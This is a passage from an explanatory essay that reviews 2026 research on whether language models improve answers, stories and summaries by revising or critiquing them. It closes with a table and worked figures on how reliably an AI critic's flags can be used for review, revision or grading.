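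Revising an answer without new information can make it worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to guess the star rating that went with a film review, then reconsider. Squared error rose by 5% to 29% for all five models in the main test, most of which are now old. People's error fell by 18%, though their first guesses were less accurate than the models'. On multiple-choice mathematics, reconsidering made little difference to the models.

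A writer also needs to be able to reject a bad critique. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when someone challenged a model's answer, the model corrected mistakes more often than it abandoned right answers, as long as it had room to reason first.

Good evidence about stories is scarcer, because models usually score the revisions. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), scores rose most after the first revision, and later changes sometimes made a highly rated story worse. The models that scored the stories had also written the critiques. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that benchmark scores nearly always improved when a model trained to revise its own writing did so. Neither result shows that the revised stories contained fewer contradictions.

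Revision can also change things that nobody complained about. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5 mini revised essays using feedback from human experts. Even when told to make minimal edits, it changed the essays' meaning more than human writers did when revising them. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three recent models were asked only to improve 300 personal narratives, and each model significantly changed all 13 features of style the researchers measured.

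A good test on stories would compare revisions based on real critiques with revisions based on random ones, to separate the effect of the critique from the effect of rewriting itself. *CraftAlign* (2026) includes a random control, but its reviewers choose the stories that seem most human. A test for hallucination would also need readers to count the contradictions in each story before and after revision.

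### Which uses the evidence supports

| Use | Support | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing a person to a quoted passage | Good | Confirm that the quotation is in the source, then read it in context |
| Ranking work for review | Fairly good for definite errors | Also review a random sample of unflagged work |
| Revising automatically | Mixed; best for poor summaries and specific errors | Compare both versions with the source, and reject new unsupported claims |
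| Serving as the only grade | Weak | Test regularly against human labels and planted errors |

When a critic points to a passage, a person can judge the evidence without trusting the critic. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but only a reader can tell whether it supports the complaint. McAleese and colleagues' human–model teams still let some invented bugs through, so a person's approval doesn't guarantee that a complaint is correct. This approach works less well when the complaint is that something is missing from the source, because there is no passage to quote, and checking is especially hard when the source is long.

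A critic can be useful for ranking even if most of its flags are wrong. In the invented batch, someone who reads the 18 or so flagged sentences will see about five of the six errors, compared with about one if they read 18 sentences at random. The unflagged sentences still have an error rate of about 1.5%, and a small sample can't confirm a rate that low. If reviewers find no errors in 100 unflagged sentences, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

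Automatic revision should start from specific complaints and let the writer leave the text unchanged. For a story, the author should also approve the changes, because a checker that compares facts won't detect that a revision has lost the story's voice or explained away a deliberate ambiguity.

Using the example critic's flags as the only grade would be unfair to individual summaries. If a summary passes only when it has no flags, and flags are independent, a flawless five-sentence summary fails 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while one with a single wrong sentence passes 13% of the time. Averaging over many summaries would even out random mistakes, but it wouldn't correct for a critic that consistently flags reasonable inferences.
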